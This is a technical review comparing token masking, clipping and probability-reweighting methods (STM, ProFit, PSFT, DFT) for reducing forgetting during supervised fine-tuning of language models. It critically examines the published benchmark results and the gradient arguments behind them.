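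The softmax derivative predicts the Llama result. A random mask preserves the proportions of probable and improbable tokens, so the average direction of the update stays the same, and Adam largely cancels any change in its length. The most probable quarter of the tokens contributes very little to the update. Masking random tokens or the most probable ones should therefore barely matter, yet on Gemma each recovered about 30 points of BWT. The most likely explanation is that Gemma's baseline BWT of −38.2% is unstable. About 85% of that decline came from two tests, GSM8K (58.5% to 19.3%) and BIRD (13.9% to 5.1%), and almost any disturbance to the training may have been enough to avoid the collapse on them. Wu and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without repeated runs, so it is unknown how far the baseline would move with a different random seed. The evidence that the choice of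 tokens matters is therefore stronger on Llama.

The results for different thresholds on Gemma are another problem for the gradient argument. Masking only tokens with p below 0.001, which make up 6.26% of the total, produced 91% of STM's reduction in forgetting. Those tokens supply less than a third of the summed 1 − p at the start of training, because 1 − p is barely larger at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.04. The size of the first update therefore can't explain why they caused so much of the forgetting. They may be harmful because they take longest to learn and so keep producing large gradients, or because their updates point in a worse direction. The Gemma baseline's instability may also account for some of the effect.

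The pattern was different on MATH. For Gemma, only 2.5% of tokens had a perplexity above 1,000, and masking them did little to reduce forgetting. The individual scores imply a BWT of about −34%, against −36.7% for plain SFT. A threshold of 25 masked 9.3% of tokens and brought BWT to about −7%. How many tokens a developer has to mask therefore depends on the training set. Of the three thresholds, only the strict one preserved the target skill on MBPP, though the nearly identical mask at 1.5 also did.

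Two alternative ways of choosing tokens did worse. Using the larger Gemma 2 9B to choose tokens for the 2B model on MBPP gave a BWT of −3.8% and a TI of −7.3%, probably because some tokens have low perplexity under the larger model but not under the smaller one. The other method trains the model on all tokens, then starts over and trains only on those whose perplexity fell in the first run. Gemma trained this way on MATH scored 1.1% on GSM8K and 6.0% on ARC-Challenge, even lower than after plain SFT. The tokens kept for the second run resemble the "anchors" of Shen, Hu and colleagues, which also became more probable during training and ruined the model when it trained on them alone.

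### Smaller steps and smaller weight changes

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to make a model forget less, so a new method should be compared with it. Plain SFT on MBPP gave Llama a BWT of −34.7% at the standard rate of 2e-5 and −1.6% at 1e-7. For Gemma, the lower rate improved BWT from −38.2% to −4.7%. STM was still ahead at the low rate, with 1.39% for Llama and 0.51% for Gemma, but its lead had shrunk from more than 30 points to about 3 points for Llama and 5 for Gemma.

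The low rate did not hurt plain SFT's performance on the target task. The original Llama solved 224 of MBPP's 378 test problems. After plain SFT, it solved 219 at 2e-5 and 227 at 1e-7. With STM, it solved 231 at the higher rate and 229 at the lower. These differences are small enough to be chance, and they suggest that Llama had little to learn from MBPP by any method. STM's practical advantage here is that it caused no appreciable forgetting at any learning rate Wu and colleagues tried, from 1e-7 to 1e-4, whereas someone using plain SFT would have to search for a safe rate.

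The weights moved much less under STM. Wu and colleagues found that the norm of Llama's LoRA correction was 17.75 after plain SFT on MBPP and 0.55 after STM. Under Adam, masking a quarter of the tokens would not normally reduce the total movement 32-fold. This may be because the gradients of the remaining tokens vary from batch to batch, so that they partly cancel in Adam's running average and the weights move back and forth with little net change.

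Wu, Tam and colleagues, in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, the slides for their conference presentation, conclude that smaller parameter changes lead to less forgetting. Their own paper contains evidence against so simple a rule. It includes runs that held the weights back by other means: weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step; dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; and a penalty on divergence (KL) from a reference model's predictions. These are the figures for Llama on MBPP, in order of weight change:

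| Training | Norm of weight change | BWT (%) | TI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 17.75 | −34.71 | −2.23 |
| Rephrased answers | 7.31 | −5.32 | −9.58 |
| Self-generated answers | 6.53 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| No weight decay, 5% dropout | 0.75 | −9.24 | −9.82 |
| Weight decay 0.2, 30% dropout | 0.71 | −3.50 | −8.03 |
| STM | 0.55 | 1.90 | 3.12 |
| Weight decay 0.5, 30% dropout | 0.54 | −11.15 | 2.86 |
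| KL penalty | 0 | −0.24 | 2.24 |

The learning-rate sweep shows that forgetting depends on how far the weights move, but it also depends on the direction. The model trained on self-generated answers moved about twelve times as far as the one with the strongest weight decay, yet it forgot nothing, while the weight-decay model lost 11%. Gemma's weights moved slightly further when it was trained on rephrased answers than on the references (5.78 against 5.69), but BWT was −3.23% with the rephrased answers and −38.19% with the references.

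The comparison also has flaws. The run with no weight decay and 5% dropout is barely regularised, so regularisation cannot explain why its norm fell from 17.75 to 0.75. Wu and colleagues chose among checkpoints taken between 50 and 300 steps, so some of the regularised runs may have stopped earlier. If the weight change in the run with the KL penalty really was close to zero, then an almost unchanged model gained 2.24% on MBPP, and STM's 3.12% gain is hardly distinguishable from the result of no training.

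### Weaknesses in the evidence for STM

The most serious doubt is about how much the models learned. Gemma solved the same number of MBPP problems before and after STM (a TI of 0.00%), so on MBPP the method may have prevented forgetting by preventing learning. MATH is a better test because both models improved there, Gemma by 7.83% and Llama by 6.37%, while BWT stayed within 3% of zero. In absolute terms, though, each gained only about two percentage points.

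The training sets are also small. MBPP has 374 training examples, and 300 steps covered about five or six epochs. None of the models has more than ten billion weights. When Gemma was trained on MBPP with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, STM raised its BWT from −31.87% to −0.13%, but its score on the trained task still fell by 8.81%. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of weight vectors separately, plain SFT on MBPP gave Llama a BWT of only −1.89%, so there was little forgetting to prevent.

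Some models forgot little when trained on MBPP, whichever method was used. Gemma 2 9B improved on untrained tasks after plain SFT, with a BWT of 4.67%. STM reduced that to 2.58% but raised TI from 7.14% to 13.49%. Mistral 7B's BWT, calculated from its individual scores, was about 5% with plain SFT and 14% with STM. OLMo 2 7B fits the original claim better, since STM improved its BWT from −9.05% to −0.50%, but even with STM it ended up 6.12% worse at MBPP.

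Part of the measured forgetting may be a loss of answer format. The GSM8K test accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, while the MATH prompt requires a last line beginning with "Answer:". After plain SFT on MATH, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 31.7% to 0.0%. A seven-billion-parameter model is unlikely to forget all its school arithmetic in a few hours of training on harder mathematics, and a change of answer format would also produce a score of zero. STM may therefore preserve the model's tendency to follow a format more than its knowledge.

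Finally, the paper's tables are inconsistent. Plain SFT of Gemma on MBPP has a TI of −21.76%, −25.2% or −15.5%, depending on the table. STM's BWT for Llama on MBPP appears as −0.16%, 0.2%, −0.3% and 1.90%, and only the last matches the individual scores. A table of thresholds for Llama is labeled MBPP but repeats figures from the MATH runs. For the mildest mask, it lists a BWT of −19.6%, but the scores on the separate tasks imply about −4.7%. These inconsistencies don't overturn a contrast between −35% and roughly zero, but they make differences of a few points in this paper not very reliable.

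### A test on a million translations

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* provides independent evidence from experiments that trained every weight on about a million sentence pairs per run. The experiments also used the original model to select tokens for masking, but they masked a fixed share, the 15% or 25% with the highest perplexity, instead of applying a threshold. The paper measured translation quality with COMET, a neural scoring model, and general skills with an average over eight benchmarks.

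STM worked moderately well when Llama 3.2 1B was trained to translate from Arabic. Plain SFT raised COMET from 75.8 to 84.3 and lowered the general average from 44.9% to 36.8%. STM reached 81.9 and 41.3%, so it prevented a little over half of the forgetting but lost a little over a quarter of the learning. It preserved general skills by a similar amount for Spanish. For Amharic, which the original model could barely translate, STM prevented almost no forgetting (the general average was 39.1%, against 38.6% with plain SFT) and reduced the COMET gain from 25.9 points to 20.3. When a model hardly knows a language, much of what it has to learn is in the improbable tokens.

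In STM's largest test by far, on Llama 3.1 8B, masking improbable tokens made forgetting worse. The general average started at 66.8%. Training on Spanish lowered it to 55.8% with plain SFT and 53.0% with STM, and training on Arabic lowered it to 58.5% and 56.0%, respectively. The model also learned less with STM, with a COMET gain of 0.5 on Spanish against 1.0 with plain SFT. The model size, data and translation directions all changed between the two stages, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal. The settings were also only lightly retuned for the larger model.

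### ProFit and replaceable wording

*ProFit* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) masks improbable tokens for a different reason. A question usually has many good answers, but SFT trains the model on one of them as if every other wording were wrong. Training on several reference answers per question could address this, but it multiplies the cost of the data and did not consistently help in the paper's pilot. With three answers instead of one, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. *ProFit* therefore keeps the single answer and tries to train only on the parts that any good answer would share.

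To find those parts, Gemini 3 Pro compared several reference answers and labeled each token as core (essential to the reasoning) or trivial (an interchangeable matter of style). Qwen3-4B-Base supplied the token probabilities. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens had a long tail at low probabilities and made up most of the tokens there. The two distributions differed significantly (p = 10⁻⁶).

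That test shows that the groups differ in probability, but not how well probability separates them. With many tokens, the p-value can be tiny even when the distributions overlap heavily. The result also follows partly from how the tokens were labeled, since wording that varies between answers is bound to be harder to predict. Other researchers dispute how much of the information in improbable tokens can be discarded, and Liu and colleagues themselves expect their assumption to hold mainly for reasoning and mathematics.

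ProFit's rule is to train on a token only if the model currently gives it a probability above a threshold τ:

mₜ = 1 if pₜ > τ, otherwise 0

Here pₜ comes from the model being trained, at the current step. The gradient computation treats the mask as a constant, so the gradient has no term for moving a token across the threshold.

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound like that of Yang and colleagues, but for the gradient with respect to the weights. The proof assumes that the weights can move the logits in every direction. This is true when fine-tuning trains the output layer, because each vocabulary item has its own row of weights there. The assumption fails when that layer is frozen, as it commonly is with LoRA.

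### ProFit's results

Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Findings of ACL 2026*, fine-tuned eight models for one epoch on 2,000 general instruction examples. Five were base models, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, and three were finished instruction models. The table gives average accuracy over GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 of the MATH problems), AIME 2024 and IFEval:

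| Starting model | Before (%) | Plain SFT (%) | ProFit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.67 | 28.51 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.92 | 41.39 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.08 | 51.20 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.07 | 28.03 | 28.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.07 | 26.70 | 27.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 21.65 | 20.77 | 22.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.18 | 46.37 | 46.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.71 | 52.88 | 54.88 |

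ProFit beat plain SFT on every model, by 3 to 11 points on the Qwen3 models and by about half a point or less on OLMo and Llama. Most of the 11-point lead on Qwen3-4B-Base came from two tests, GSM8K and IFEval. Plain SFT lowered the model's GSM8K score from 82.5% to 55.4%, whereas ProFit raised it to 87.6%. ProFit led by 17.5 points on IFEval and by 0.2 to 3.1 points on the other three tests.

The instruction models are more informative about forgetting because they had already learned the answer format. ProFit's average was above the original model's in two cases and below it in the third. Instruction following showed a persistent loss, which gains in mathematics offset in the average. On IFEval, the 7B model fell from 69.3% to 62.0% with plain SFT and to 63.8% with ProFit. The 3B model fell from 59.0% to 57.4% with plain SFT and to 52.2% with ProFit. Also, none of the five tests is entirely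 unrelated to the training data, which consist of general instructions.

On a second set of tests, covering common sense, school science, programming, history and chemistry, ProFit beat plain SFT by 4.6 points on Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 2.8 points on the 14B model, but trailed it by 0.9 points on the 4B model.

ProFit's ablations support its choice of tokens more clearly than STM's do. Training only on tokens below the threshold did worse than plain SFT at every threshold, while training only on tokens above it did better. GPQA-Diamond scores fell slightly as the threshold rose, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the mask was removing rare names and terms. In a longer run, ProFit averaged 60.1% after one epoch, while plain SFT peaked at 54.9% over five. Liu and colleagues also used ProFit to prepare Qwen3-0.6B-Base for reinforcement learning, after which it scored 57.3% on MATH-500, compared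 with 53.1% when reinforcement learning began from the base model. The comparison doesn't include a run that began from plain SFT.

### A fixed mask or a recomputed one

At the first training step, STM and ProFit would select the same tokens if they used the same threshold. Their selections diverge as the model learns. STM never trains on a token it has masked, however probable that token later becomes, whereas ProFit starts training on it once its probability rises above the threshold. The probability can rise without any direct training on the token because the model shares its weights across positions. For example, "That" might begin with a probability of 0.02 in the answer about Paris and 0.5 in another answer. Training on the second occurrence would also make the first more probable.

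A recomputed mask can therefore readmit many of the tokens it first removed. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and ten of the 24 improbable tokens in the 100-token response have risen in probability from 0.05 to 0.5. A fixed mask still excludes all 24, but a recomputed mask readmits those ten. Together they contribute 5.0 to the sum of 1 − p, more than the 3.8 from the 76 probable tokens. Recomputing the mask lets the model learn new material gradually, starting with the tokens that have become more probable, but it also weakens the protection, particularly over many epochs.

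The opposite change, a fall in probability, could do harm if the mask is recomputed. If a token starts at 0.45 and updates from other tokens push it down to 0.35, a recomputed mask drops it, and nothing in the loss pushes it back up. A fixed mask keeps training on the token, which raises its probability again. Recomputing the mask therefore excludes the tokens on which fine-tuning has disturbed the model's original prediction.

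*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) masks positions where the model in training is highly uncertain or where its predictions have drifted from those of a reference model. It argues that further imitation at these positions would increase the drift, and replaces the ordinary loss there with a penalty based on entropy and divergence. If the reference is the starting model, there is no divergence to detect at the first step, so this part of the mask only makes sense if the program recomputes it during training.

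Recomputing the mask during training takes slightly less compute than basing it on the original model. Training calculates every token's probability anyway, so ProFit needs no extra pass and no second model. STM needs one pass over the data beforehand, which takes little compute for a few hundred examples. The translation experiments used a frozen copy of the original model for STM's masks, and those runs took about 127 GPU hours on the 8B model, compared with about 116 on the same number and type of GPUs when the mask was based on the model in training.

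Neither paper tests which kind of mask preserves more. STM and ProFit use different models, training data and benchmarks, and they also compute the mask at different times. ProFit's main runs lasted a single epoch, which leaves little time for the two kinds of mask to diverge. A proper comparison would train one model on one dataset for several epochs, with the same threshold, and change only whether the mask is recomputed.

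## Clipping each token's update

Clipping is more gradual than masking, which either trains on a token at full strength or leaves it out. Clipping limits each increase in an improbable token's probability to a small proportion, but allows another increase later.

### Global and token-wise clipping

Most fine-tuning code already includes a step called gradient clipping, which does a different job. It measures the norm of the whole batch's gradient and, if the norm exceeds a limit c, shrinks the gradient to that length:

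∇L ← ∇L × min(1, c/‖∇L‖)

Global clipping shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor. For example, halving the gradient for the 100-token response would leave the improbable tokens' share at 86%. Clipping protects a run from the occasional batch with an extreme gradient by reducing that batch's weight relative to its neighbours, but it doesn't damp improbable tokens relative to other tokens in the same batch.

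Token-wise clipping applies its limit to each target token separately. Some papers use the name for masking instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), for example, uses "token-level clipping" to mean discarding every token whose probability is below 0.2.

### The probability ratio

The usual rule comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to take several updates from each batch of sampled data without moving the model too far. PPO keeps a reference copy of the model and compares the two probabilities of each token:

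r = p / q

where p is the token's current probability and q its probability under the reference copy. Training then maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, ε is the clip range, and the clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearer endpoint. The program periodically copies the current weights into the reference, which resets all the ratios to 1.

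To adapt this to SFT, Zhu and colleagues treat every target token as correct and set A to 1. The objective for a token then simplifies to min(r, 1 + ε), and its gradient is

- r × ∇log p, if r is at most 1 + ε
- zero, if r is greater than 1 + ε

Just after a refresh, r is 1 and the update equals the SFT update, so an improbable token affects it as strongly as it would without clipping. Clipping takes effect only after the token's probability has risen since the refresh. If a target token has instead become less probable, it keeps its gradient, but the gradient is smaller because r is below 1.

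Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit, as Schulman and colleagues explain, but it does not stop the ratio from exceeding it. A single large step can still push a token's ratio well past 1 + ε, and updates on other tokens can raise it further because the tokens share weights.

### How far an improbable token can rise

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with a clip range of 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, a gain of 0.002, before its gradient disappears. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, so clipping doesn't prevent it from gaining the full 0.1. The same is true of any token that starts above 0.83.

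A token with probability 0.01 and one with probability 0.9 face the same limit of a 20% rise. Raising a token's logit by 0.3, with the other logits fixed, takes the first from 0.01 to 0.0135, which exceeds the limit. The same change takes the second from 0.9 to only 0.924, a rise of less than 3%. Clipping therefore mostly restrains improbable tokens, even though the rule sets no separate limit for them.

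The permitted gains compound. If the token that started at a probability of 0.01 reached its ceiling before every refresh, its probability would be about 0.06 after ten refreshes and 0.55 after 22. With a clip range of 0.28, it would pass 0.5 after 16 refreshes.

Many reinforcement-learning researchers consider this restraint a defect. *DAPO* found that the tokens hitting the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and raised that limit from 0.2 to 0.28 to give unlikely tokens more room. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ratio limit blocks a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, which moves almost no probability, but can permit a fall from 0.99 to 0.80. *BandPO* (2026) similarly objects that the permitted rise shrinks to zero as p approaches zero.

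Qi and colleagues limit the divergence between the two models' predictions instead of the ratio. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses a simple version of this, in which the sampled token's probability may change by at most a fixed amount. If that amount were 0.2, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.21, and most of the damping would disappear.

I think the disagreement comes largely from the difference between the two settings. In reinforcement learning, the model itself produced the improbable token, and a reward may have shown that it was useful, whereas in SFT the token may only reflect someone else's wording. Researchers disagree even within reinforcement learning, though. Yang and colleagues improved their models by reducing the influence of improbable tokens with Lopti and Advantage Reweighting.

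### Clipping before reinforcement learning

*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the most direct claim for clipping in SFT. It attributes the loss of earlier knowledge primarily to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, and applies token-wise clipping to them during SFT on expert examples, before reinforcement learning. On agentic benchmarks, where a model has to make a series of decisions to complete a task, clipping reduced out-of-distribution forgetting by 11.54% and improved performance after reinforcement learning by 7.09%.

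Standard SFT is the baseline for both figures, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they are percentage points or proportions of the baseline. If standard SFT lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks by 20 points, for example, a proportional reduction of 11.54% in forgetting would leave a loss of 17.7 points, whereas a reduction of 11.54 points would leave 8.5. If the figure is proportional, nearly nine tenths of the forgetting remained, which would only weakly support the claim that improbable tokens are its main cause. The abstract also omits the clip range, the models and the benchmark names.

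The paper reports that the model's internal representations drifted less under clipping. A lower learning rate, or almost any other method that changes the model less, would also reduce drift, so this finding is weak evidence about which tokens are responsible.

### Results of Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning

Zhu and colleagues report much more detailed results for a closely related method, Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning (PSFT). They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems with long worked solutions, using a clip range of 0.28. They compared PSFT with plain SFT, SFT plus a KL penalty, and PSFT after a warm-up phase of plain SFT. The target score below averages six mathematics benchmarks, and the general score averages six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. IFEval is listed separately because its scores follow a very different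 pattern.

| Model | Training | Target (%) | General (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 38.0 | 57.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen | SFT | 48.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen | SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen | Warm-up, then PSFT | 48.2 | 59.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen | PSFT | 47.0 | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama | None | 20.1 | 48.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama | SFT | 36.8 | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama | SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
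| Llama | Warm-up, then PSFT | 38.4 | 56.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama | PSFT | 35.9 | 57.5 | 69.8 |

The general average rose under every method, so the forgetting here is almost entirely in instruction following. Plain SFT lowered IFEval scores by 20 points with Qwen and 45 with Llama. PSFT lowered them by only 1 and 8, but scored about one point lower on the target task. The runs that warmed up with plain SFT before clipping had the best mathematics scores, but their IFEval scores were as low as after plain SFT alone. The warm-up was therefore enough to cause the forgetting, and clipping afterwards did not reverse it.

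PSFT also preserved knowledge when Zhu and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on text-only mathematics. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 63.1% to 45.4% with SFT but only to 62.4% with PSFT, while its mathematics scores were similar under both. They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 88.5% on IFEval after PSFT and 50.6% after SFT.

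The main comparison has a serious weakness, however. SFT ran at a learning rate of 2e-5 and PSFT at 1e-6. A further set of runs on Qwen varied the rates:

| Training | Learning rate | Examples per update | AIME 2024 and 2025 (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2e-5 | 256 | 22.6 | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| SFT | 5e-6 | 256 | 21.9 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| PSFT | 1e-6 | 32 | 20.7 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
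| PSFT | 3e-6 | 32 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

Reducing the SFT learning rate to a quarter closed more than three quarters of the IFEval gap between SFT and PSFT and lowered the AIME score by less than a point. STM's lead over plain SFT also shrank when Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate. PSFT still leads by 2 to 4 points on IFEval, which is small for a comparison without repeated runs.

The nominal learning rates differ more than the effective ones, because PSFT takes eight updates for every 256 examples and SFT takes one. Eight steps at 3e-6 would add up to 2.4e-5, slightly more than the higher SFT rate, if they all went in the same direction, but only about 8.5e-6 if they were at right angles to one another. The true figure probably lies between these, so a lower effective rate may not explain all of PSFT's advantage.

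### Sensitivity to the clip range

Zhu and colleagues recommend a clip range of 0.2 or 0.28. Without clipping, the gradient norms were large and unstable, and the mathematics scores fluctuated. Moderate values gave steadier training and better results. These tests measured performance on the target task, so they don't show how the clip range affects forgetting.

They don't isolate the effect of clipping from ordinary SFT either, because PSFT without the limit maximises r itself, and the gradient of r is r times that of log p. A token whose probability has tripled since the refresh therefore has three times the weight it would have in SFT, which is a plausible source of the instability. Schulman and colleagues tested the unclipped ratio on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Training without a limit scored −0.39, worse than a random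 policy, while clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. The customary value of 0.2 did best there, but the setting is very unlike language modelling, and the theory gives no reason why 0.2 should be the right value for preserving a language model's skills.

### Which tokens reach the limit

The main PSFT runs refreshed the reference once per batch of 256 examples and split each batch into eight updates of 32, so each example contributed to only one update between refreshes. In the first update, every ratio was 1, so the gradient was the same as in ordinary SFT. In the other seven, a token could exceed its limit only if earlier updates on other examples had raised its probability.

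A technical term that occurs in a single example might therefore never reach the limit, however improbable it was, while a word that recurs throughout the data would reach it often. The clipped tokens that Zhu and colleagues show fit this account, as they are mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark the long, self-correcting style of the training solutions. They resemble the anchors of Shen, Hu and colleagues. So PSFT may protect the model mainly by slowing its adoption of a new style, and only incidentally by restraining improbable tokens in general.

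### Gradual learning compared with masking

Unlike STM, clipping trains on every token, and each refresh of the reference model lets an improbable token's probability rise again. When Zhu and colleagues kept the original Qwen model as a permanent reference, learning almost stopped. AIME 2024 rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%, and IFEval from 73.9% to 76.5%. With this reference, a token that starts at probability 0.01 stops getting its own updates above 0.0128, which is close to masking it. Refreshing the reference every eight updates raised AIME 2024 to 19.4%, with IFEval at 73.0%.

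PSFT learns more gradually than SFT, so it needs more training. On Qwen, the best checkpoint for mathematics came after about 7.3 epochs with PSFT and 3.9 with SFT. Zhu and colleagues found a similar delay when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on UltraFeedback, a set of general responses that a judge had rated highly. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to difficult user requests, SFT reached a win rate of 17.9% after five epochs, while PSFT reached 11.4% after five and 17.4% after ten.

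Despite their slower start, the PSFT models finished ahead of the SFT models after further training. Zhu and colleagues continued training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two responses relative to the worse one. The five-epoch PSFT model then reached 36.4% on Arena-Hard, the ten-epoch one 30.2% and the SFT model 26.5%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also reversed PSFT's small deficit. Afterward, the target average was 53.3% for the Qwen model that began with PSFT and 52.4% for the one that began with SFT. The corresponding Llama averages were 41.8% and 40.5%. PSFT's relative gains over SFT were therefore 1.7% and 3.1%, smaller than the 7.09% in the 2026 paper. Zhu and colleagues credit PSFT's higher entropy, which leaves the model more varied answers to try during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did not restore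 the instruction-following ability lost during SFT. The Qwen model that began with SFT stayed at 53.9% on IFEval, compared with 73.7% for the one that began with PSFT.

The choice between masking and clipping therefore depends partly on what the improbable tokens contain. If they include a new name or an unfamiliar method of proof, clipping lets the model learn it gradually, whereas a fixed mask removes all direct training on it. But clipping treats differences in wording the same way, so given enough epochs, the model will also learn to start its answer about Paris with "That".

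## Rescaling each token's loss by its probability

Unlike clipping, which starts with a full update, rescaling shrinks an improbable token's update from the first training step, and shrinks it more the less probable the token is. The loss becomes

L = −Σ wₜ log pₜ

where wₜ is the weight on the token at position t. Plain SFT sets every weight to 1, and masking sets each weight to either 0 or 1. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) and Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) compute the weight from the token's current probability, so they need no reference copy of the model.

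### SFT as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced DFT in August 2025 and derived it from reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient method samples a response y from the model and moves the weights along the reward for y times ∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of the whole response. SFT samples nothing, but they rewrite its gradient as if it did:

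−∇log π(y*) = E[1/π(y) × match(y, y*) × (−∇log π(y))]

Here y* is the example response, and E averages over responses sampled from the model. The match function is 1 if the sample reproduces the example exactly and 0 otherwise. In this form SFT looks like reinforcement learning with the match function as the reward and an extra factor of 1/π(y). Wu, Zhou and colleagues attribute much of SFT's poor generalisation to this factor. It is very large when the model gives the example a low probability, and they argue that this makes the gradients too large and training unstable. Multiplying the loss by the probability cancels the factor.

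Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the gradient stays finite despite the factor. The model rarely samples an improbable response, which cancels the factor exactly. The same holds for a single token. The model would produce "That", with a probability of 0.02, in one draw out of 50, and each such draw would carry a factor of 50. The average is 50 × 0.02 = 1, the ordinary SFT weight, and the norm of the logit gradient stays below √2. The factor would make a gradient estimate from a handful of samples unreliable, because most samples would contribute nothing and a few would contribute a great deal. SFT avoids this problem because it computes the gradient directly from the example.

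The comparison with reinforcement learning is still useful for understanding the relative sizes of updates. If "That" earned a reward of 1 and every other token earned nothing, the average reinforcement learning update toward "That" would be a fiftieth the size of the SFT update, and DFT reproduces that average. DFT does not make the data on-policy, though, because the context at each position still comes from the example rather than from the model's own output.

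### How DFT changes the update

The practical version of DFT weights each token separately:

L = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without it, training would minimise −p log p, which shrinks as p falls from 1/e (about 0.37) towards zero, so targets with probabilities below 1/e would become even less probable. With it, the gradient of each term is −p∇log p = −∇p. DFT therefore maximises the target token's probability, whereas SFT maximises its log probability.

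At the target's logit, the pull is 1 − p under SFT and p(1 − p) under DFT:

| Token probability (p) | SFT: 1 − p | DFT: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The token at 0.01 pulls about ten times as hard as the one at 0.9 under SFT, but about a ninth as hard under DFT. Under DFT, tokens near 0.5 pull hardest, and tokens at 0.05 and 0.95 pull equally, at 0.0475 each. In the response with 76 tokens at 0.95 and 24 at 0.05, switching from SFT to DFT therefore reduces the improbable tokens' share of the total pull from 86% to 24%, the same as their share of the token count.

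DFT also slows the rise of a token's probability. The slowdown is slight once the probability reaches about 0.5, but very low probabilities hardly change. Suppose one other token has all the remaining probability and updates from other tokens don't affect either logit. Under plain gradient descent, "That" would take about twelve times as long to rise from 0.02 to 0.5 with DFT as with SFT, but only about 1.3 times as long to rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

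Wu, Zhou and colleagues also tried giving every token in a response the same weight. The loss nearly vanished when that weight was the probability of the whole response, which is about 10⁻³³ for the 100-token response. They then used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.47 for the same response. Like global gradient clipping, this leaves the improbable tokens' share at 86%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.2% on mathematics with the geometric mean, 18.0% with plain SFT and 31.6% with DFT. DFT's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from redistributing weight within responses.

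### Results of DFT

The main experiments trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024:

| Model | Before (%) | Plain SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
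| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT's gains over the original models were 1.7 to 7.5 times as large as SFT's. Li and colleagues later confirmed the result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using LoRA and three random seeds, with averages of 32.3% for DFT and 15.4% for SFT. The scores before fine-tuning are less reliable. Li and colleagues measured 10.0% for the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmarks, less than half the figure in the table, so these scores depend heavily on the prompt, and part of every gain is probably due to answer format.

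DFT's lead over SFT shrank from 13.6 points to 9 with better training data. When Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on filtered solutions from DeepSeek-R1, SFT reached 29.2% and DFT 38.2%.

In a further experiment, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Plain SFT on these answers gave an average score of 24.0% and DFT gave 35.4%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO gave 32.0%. Answers that the model wrote itself should contain few tokens that conflict with its confident predictions, so protection from unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain DFT's 11-point lead over plain SFT.

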